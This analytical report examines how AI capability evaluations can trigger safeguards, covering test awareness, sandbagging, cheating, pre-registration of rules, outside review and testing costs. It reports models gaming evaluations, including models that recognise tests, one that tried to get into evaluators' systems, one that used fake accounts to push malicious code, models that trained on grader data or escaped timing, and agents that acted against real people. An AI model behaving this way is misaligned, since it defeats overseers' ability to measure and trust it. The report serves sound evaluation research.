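The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

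Test awareness is a serious problem for triggers based on behaviour, such as sabotage or deception, and a smaller one for triggers based on capability, such as answering virology questions. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, testers learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. In a capability test, testers want the model to try as hard as it can, so recognising the test does no harm unless the model then holds back.

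A model can also consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how often models do act on it, by examining their internals. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and nobody can correct the scores without one.

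During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A developer that relaxed a safeguard because of the improvement would be assuming that better training explains it.

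### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also delay a trigger directly by deliberately underperforming on a capability test. A model that could answer 60 percent of the questions would only have to miss slightly more than one in six of the ones it could answer to fall below a 50 percent threshold.

As of late 2025, there was little sign of models deliberately underperforming without being told to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of UK AISI's research, reports that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but that there was no evidence that they did so spontaneously. In December 2025, AISI tested ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance.

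That reassurance is a year old, and evaluators who rely on reading a model's reasoning to find out whether it is trying will now miss more than they did then. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the best model tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked.

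Testing a series of snapshots helps a little. If a model started to underperform halfway through training, its scores would drop or flatten while its general ability kept rising, and the developer could investigate. The scores of a model that held back from the start would not show this change.

### Cheating that inflates scores

When models cheat, they push scores the other way. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through actions that break the rules or fall outside the task, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds that every model it checked at least sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests, and that more capable models did not cheat more often. A configuration error made one task impossible to solve, but the model kept trying, and even ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

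Asking a model afterwards is an unreliable way to check for cheating. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. AISI uses another model to flag suspicious transcripts and has people review them before it publishes capability results. This slows testing, and sometimes cheating can't be fully corrected for. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

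Anthropic found two new tricks when it tested Mythos Preview on AI research tasks. In a task to speed up language model training, Mythos Preview moved the computation to a function outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the final scores and had people check the highest scores.

A developer's choice to exclude or count attempts in which the model cheated can determine whether a trigger fires. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 40 honest failures and 20 successes through cheating. Its score is 60 percent if the cheats count as successes, 50 percent if the developer excludes them and 40 percent if they count as failures. A trigger set at 45 percent would fire under the first two rules but not the third. The 40 percent figure may understate the model's ability,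 since the model might have succeeded honestly in some of the attempts where it cheated.

### Whether frequent testing makes gaming easier

Testing a snapshot doesn't change its weights, so a model learns from being tested only if test questions or transcripts end up in later training data, or if the developer uses the scores to decide how to train.

The second way, choosing the lowest-scoring of several versions, is harder to avoid. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of its post-training, each with a true score of 50 percent on a weapons test, and keeps the one that scores lowest. If the rule wrongly clears a model this dangerous 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten passes. This can happen even if nobody trains on the questions. Retesting the chosen version on fresh questions would bring the error rate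 back to 5 percent.

Frequent behavioural testing gives a developer more chances to train away an alarming result without removing the tendency behind it. However, a long series of results is harder to fake than a single one, but only if some of the tests don't influence training decisions.

### Rules and tests fixed in advance

Most of the developers' choices would do less harm if outsiders could see how they were made.

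| Choice | What the public usually sees | What would expose a convenient choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting in effective compute | One multiple | The weighting, published before the run |
| Start and end of a run | Dates, at most | Logs of hardware use |
| Elicitation | One score | Transcripts and an outside retest of the snapshot |
| Benchmarks in an index | One trend | A list of every benchmark, including dropped ones |
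| Breakpoint | A few ratios | Results for every reasonable breakpoint |
| Forecast | One date, if any | The data and the rejected curves |

The easiest remedy is to register the rules before the results exist. A developer could tell a regulator or an outside evaluator which benchmarks it will use, how it will score cheated attempts, how much effort it will put into elicitation and which breakpoint it will use. The spread from 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's analysis shows how much freedom this would remove. Epoch AI's method is a good default for choosing between curves, because it compares how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. Registered rules go out of date, so the plan should also cover how to replace a benchmark, including a period when the old and new ones both run.

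Held-out tests guard against contamination. Anthropic asked Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, to grade its models on a biological design task that used unpublished sequences. Mythos Preview beat three quarters of the 57 people who had attempted the task, but not the best of them. Neither the model nor Anthropic could have prepared for the test, because Dyno held the answers.

A secret test becomes less useful each time it is run, because every use reveals something about it. A developer with 1,000 secret questions can run ten separate tests of 100 questions, each with a standard error of about 5 points, or one test of all 1,000 with a standard error of 1.6 points. This limited supply is another reason to use familiar questions for routine snapshots and save the secret ones for results near a threshold.

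Using several indicators makes gaming harder, as long as any one of them is enough to trigger the safeguards. If the developer can decide afterwards which indicator counts, extra indicators only give it more to choose from. They also don't help much if they all come from the same company's unpublished data.

### Outside access and published reasons

The best evidence for giving outsiders access to logs is that preparing for an outside examination once uncovered a mistake. After the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across them while assembling material for METR, which hadn't examined anything yet.

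Outside reviewers can also challenge weak reasoning. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. A company can change a survey's result by rewording the questions, so a reviewer should see the questions as well as the answers.

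A review's value depends on what the reviewers can see and what they can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR had far more access for its study of research acceleration. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

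Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers, which is a fair concern. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. The public has to trust METR instead of checking the evidence, but that is better than having to trust the company. Outside evaluators testing snapshots during a training run would need the same rights, and snapshots recent enough to be worth testing.

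Companies should also publish their reasons whenever a trigger goes off and they decide not to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that some companies weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate revision without a log of changes. Anthropic does better here, since its August report lists the changes to its policy, including the updated thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Seven of the twelve companies the paper covers scored zero on internal audit.

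Published reasons are of limited use if the trigger is vague. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for novel biological weapons, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. A company with a vague trigger never has to override it or explain itself, because it can always decide that the trigger hasn't been met.

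## Costs and delays compared with testing before release

Anthropic said it dropped its three-month testing schedule because of the lack of time for thorough work, not the price of computing. Publicly available figures suggest that lack of time is the usual problem. Running a benchmark costs little compared with training a frontier model, while skilled staff, trials with human participants and interrupted training runs cost much more.

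### What each kind of test costs

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest tests. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 242 runs on various benchmarks cost about $46,000, or $190 each on average. Some tests cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices of up to $2,829 for GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers.

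Repeating tests to reduce noise multiplies the price. Running nine models through nine agent benchmarks once cost about $40,000, and Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would cost about $320,000. Testing many snapshots also multiplies the price. For small research models with more than a hundred saved snapshots, evaluation can cost more than pre-training.

Testing adds proportionally less to the cost of a frontier model because training one is so expensive. If a model costs $50 million to $100 million to train, running PaperBench every month for eight months adds $76,000, or roughly a tenth of a percent. Fine-tuning the snapshots to prepare them for testing costs more than the tests. For Olmo 3, one round of fine-tuning took just under 1 percent of the pre-training compute. At that ratio, preparing eight snapshots of the frontier model would cost about $4 million to $8 million.

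Developers can shorten question-and-answer benchmarks 100-fold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but Hugging Face reports only 2- to 3.5-fold savings for agent benchmarks. A correct ranking doesn't show how close a snapshot is to a threshold, so shortened tests are better for screening than for a final decision.

A good reason to spend heavily on some tests anyway is that they can show what many more people will soon be able to afford. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year, while the price of a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. At those rates, a result that takes $2,829 of computing today would cost between $3 and $314 a year later.

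Staff time is harder to estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff evaluate a model by setting up access to it, trying different scaffolds on a small set of tasks, and then launching about 1,000 runs on a larger set. The runs take a day in theory, but equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. A monthly snapshot test that took two weeks would occupy the team about half the time.

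Few prices are public for expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. If ten specialists worked full time for two weeks at $200 an hour, their fees would total $160,000.

| Test or action | Approximate cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One software benchmark pass | Several hundred dollars | Days |
| One PaperBench run | $9,500 | Days |
| Nine agent benchmarks on nine models, eight times | $320,000 | Not given |
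| Ten red-teamers (hypothetical) | $160,000 | 2 weeks |
| Laboratory trial with novices | $1.9 million | 8 weeks, plus long preparation |
| Idle training run (hypothetical) | $42 million | 2 weeks |

### Human trials

The most realistic biological test so far took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices harmless tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use frontier models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

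In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. With so few successes, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

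According to METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Creating a good biology benchmark costs a comparable amount, which METR estimates at $0.4 million for one virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions. Developers can reuse benchmarks, but models soon beat most of them. METR considers a shortage of skilled people, especially people to run the operation, a bigger obstacle than money.

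Time is the other obstacle. METR says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four frontier models came out while this trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Smaller studies can also be slow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which needed no laboratory, ten of the 57 novices worked on their tasks over two months. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run.

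Human trials therefore don't fit between training and release. They are more useful for checking what scores on cheaper benchmarks mean.

### Waiting for outside testers and pausing a run

Events unrelated to the model can also delay a company that relies on outsiders for its final check. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests in August 2026, after agents in one of them took sustained action against real people. On 1 October, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations.

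The institute was losing access to models at the same time. Kelly (2026) relayed reports that it would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. This was the second time in a month for Anthropic. The US government had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, but has since reversed that decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can reduce this risk by arranging access for several outside testers well before a launch.

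Pausing a training run costs more than any of these tests. Suppose a run uses 50,000 H100 chips at $2.50 an hour each, the price Hugging Face uses in its estimates. The chips cost $3 million a day, so two idle weeks cost $42 million. If the developer can move 80 percent of the chips to other work, the loss falls to about $8 million, plus whatever it loses by launching later. If a cheap, noisy test gives a worrying result, the developer should therefore usually run a better test before deciding whether to pause.

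### How spending affects the delay

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulates how a limited testing budget delays the discovery that a model has crossed a threshold. The model has three main inputs:

- AI ability, which follows METR's original trend, with time horizons doubling every seven months from 2025 to 2030
- the cost of each test task, which doubles when the time a person needs for it doubles
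- the test budget, as a share of what a full test would cost

A full test covers everything from tasks on which the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time to tasks on which it succeeds 10 percent of the time. When money is short, the tester drops the hardest tasks first because they cost the most. If f is the share of the full budget available, Bova's formula simplifies to

longest affordable task = f × longest task in the full test + (1 − f) × shortest task

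Suppose the full test has tasks from one hour to 64 hours long, three doublings either side of the AI's eight-hour time horizon. With half the budget, the longest task the test can include takes 32.5 hours, about half the original maximum. With a tenth of the budget, it takes 7.3 hours, so the test contains only tasks that the AI completes more than half the time and reveals little about where the AI starts to fail.

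The AI takes the affordable tasks every three months of simulated time. Bova compares two ways of scoring them. The first resembles a normal benchmark score but gives more weight to harder tasks. The other fits a curve to the successes and failures and uses it to estimate the AI's time horizon, as METR does. The threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days.

The weighted score works well only when the budget is nearly full. With less money, it detects the crossing late or not at all, because the AI can't earn points on tasks the tester has dropped. The fitted curve detects the crossing without this delay even after large budget cuts, because it can extrapolate from easier tasks. Bova recommends using the fitted curve more widely, which is attractive because changing the scoring costs much less than running the hardest tasks.

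The simulation makes this solution look better than it is. The simulated AI's success rate follows the same kind of curve that the scoring method assumes, so extrapolation is bound to work well. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its real tasks, and Bova's threshold is about 18 times that. The costs also include only running the model, not staff time, and Bova leaves how elicitation improves with more research time to future work.

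Even so, testing budgets will probably have to grow quickly. If tasks get longer in step with AI ability and computing prices stay the same, the cost of a full test would double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. With the doubling time of about three and a half months that METR now gives for recent models, it would grow almost 11-fold a year.

An earlier model shows the danger of having too few tests above the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat danger as a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assume that AI rises one level per time step. The chance of missing the crossing altogether is

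P(miss) = e^(−R)

where R is the sensitivity of the tests added up over all the levels from the threshold to the top of the scale. With equally good tests at every level, a crossing goes unnoticed for 0.5 time steps on average if the tests are sensitive and 1.5 if they are a quarter as sensitive. Even the weaker tests miss it less than 10 percent of the time. But if testing becomes very thin above level 6, the weaker tests miss it about 40 percent of the time.

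Bova and colleagues chose these numbers only for illustration, and they assume that tests never give false alarms, which makes extra testing look better than it is. But they sensibly advise testers to split their budget between tests near the model's current level of ability and harder ones, so that they can both follow the trend and recognise when the model crosses a threshold.

### One training run with four triggers

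Neither model includes the time needed to build safeguards. Suppose a run lasts eight months, the safeguards take three months to build, the model crosses a threshold at month 4, and the company plans to release it at month 10.

A pre-release test detects at month 9 that the model has crossed the capability threshold. Monthly snapshot tests detect this at month 6, because their scores lag two months behind the model's true ability. With leading indicators, a jump in a general benchmark at month 3 triggers a month of well-elicited testing, which confirms the crossing at month 4. With a correct forecast, the company begins work at month 1.

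| Trigger | Work starts | Safeguards ready | Time over the threshold without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test | Month 9 | Month 12 | 8 months |
| Monthly snapshot tests | Month 6 | Month 9 | 5 months |
| Leading indicator and deeper test | Month 4 | Month 7 | 3 months |
| Correct forecast | Month 1 | Month 4 | None |

With any trigger except the pre-release test, the company has safeguards against misuse by customers ready before the planned launch. With the pre-release test, it can still protect the public by delaying the launch for two months. Only the forecast triggers safeguards early enough to protect the weights from theft.

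### When the ranking changes

The forecast does best here because it is correct. If the company plans to finish the safeguards on the predicted date of the crossing, and that date is more than three months too late, the safeguards are ready later than with the leading indicator. The forecast is worse than monthly tests if it is more than five months too late, and worse than the pre-release test if it is more than eight months too late. Errors of that size are realistic. In the earlier example of agents fixing software, a poor scaffold moved the forecast by almost two years.

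An unbiased forecast can be much less accurate than the leading indicator or monthly tests and still leave less time without safeguards on average. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s months, the average time without safeguards is about 0.4s, because half of the errors are early and leave no gap. That average is shorter than the leading indicator's until s reaches about 7.5 months, and shorter than that of monthly tests until s reaches about 12.5 months.

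The benefit of snapshot tests likewise depends on how far their scores lag behind the model's true ability. If the lag were five months instead of two, the tests would find the crossing at month 9 and have no advantage over the pre-release test. Spending more on post-training the snapshots is worthwhile if it shortens the lag.

False alarms can also change how the methods rank. Suppose a company trains ten models, of which two cross the threshold as in the example and eight never do. Compared with monthly tests, correct forecasts for those two avoid a total of ten months without safeguards. If a month without safeguards is as bad as one false alarm, the forecasts are better than monthly tests even if they wrongly flag all eight safe models. If it is only a fifth as bad, the forecasts are worse once they wrongly flag more than two. This comparison favors monthly tests by assuming they never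 raise a false alarm, although repeated testing makes one more likely.

Hong and colleagues give an example of forecasts that were too high. Before the trial's results were known, biologists and experienced forecasters expected 12 percent of the novices without AI to succeed and 27 percent of those with it. A company that had started expensive safeguards because of this forecast would have acted earlier than the trial's main result justified, at least for that danger. The forecast would still have justified some inexpensive preparation under the cost-ratio rule.

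The four approaches also differ in ways that the example doesn't capture:

| | Pre-release test | Snapshot tests | Leading indicators | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, but paid once | Highest if each snapshot needs post-training | Low per run | Low, mostly staff time |
| Noise | Lowest | High, because the model is unfinished | Moderate, with a loose link to danger | Highest |
| Delay in the example | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months | None if correct, unlimited if wrong |
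| Easiest way to game it | Rush the elicitation | Elicit weakly and blame the unfinished model | Drop awkward benchmarks | Choose a convenient trend |
| Outside checking | Fairly easy with early access | Hard, because it needs snapshots and logs | Easy with public tests, hard with internal ones | Easy to redo with public data, but impossible to confirm in advance |

No approach is best in every row. Pre-release tests give the most reliable evidence but come last, while forecasts come first but are the least reliable, so it is better to use them together than to replace one with the other.

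### Combined designs

A sensible combination would use a forecast to decide when to start work on safeguards that take a long time to prepare, frequent cheap screens to decide when to run deeper tests, and a full test before release. The first confirmed concern from any of these would trigger any safeguard work that had not already begun.

In the example, suppose the forecast puts the crossing at month 10 instead of month 4. If developers relied on the forecast alone, the safeguards would be ready at month 10. The leading indicator would still trigger a deeper test, so the safeguards would be ready at month 7. If the indicator also failed, the forecast would still trigger work on the safeguards at month 7, two months before the pre-release test. Weekly screening at $500 per screening would cost about $17,500 over the whole run.

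If the forecast is badly late 30 percent of the time and the screen misses 20 percent of crossings, both fail only 6 percent of the time, provided their errors are independent. They may not be independent, because a new training method could improve a dangerous skill without raising general scores and also make the old trend useless. The pre-release test is partly meant to catch such cases.

In October 2024, UK AISI suggested testing systems at intervals throughout their lives, for example when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, or when a developer adds an important tool after release. Company policies already include other parts of this design, such as Microsoft's benchmark screens and the forecasts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind use to start work on safeguards early.

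Human trials can run on a separate schedule. METR proposes running them about twice a year and using the results to validate the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap because most costs are fixed, and companies could share them. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the novice trial, also suggests using such studies to assess overall risk periodically instead of repeating them for every release.

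A dangerous model could be in use for months before the next trial. METR accepts this only if the company can tighten safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. That excludes models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't take them back. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters for weapons questions probably took months to develop. Using the filters early gives the company time to make them block fewer harmless questions.

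Outside evaluators have also combined a test with a forecast. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that small further improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated research or from AI systems that copy themselves and escape control. METR then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. This was on the expected trend, and METR considered the model a low-risk improvement. This approach saves work as long as progress is steady, but the estimate ranged from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so METR could have missed a fairly large departure from the trend.

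Developers are exploring a similar shortcut between late training and release. They would thoroughly test a snapshot close to the final model, then use automated measures to check that later changes made little difference. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. If they become reliable, developers could do most of the slow testing before the final weeks and use those weeks to test whatever had changed.

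The order of the tests also affects safety. A thorough cyber test may give a model internet access and powerful tools, which is how the UK institute's agents were able to act against real people. A developer can begin with short tests in a closed environment and allow more access only if the results suggest that it can contain the model. The developer may have to strengthen the test environment before testing a very capable model, and should include that work in the lead time.
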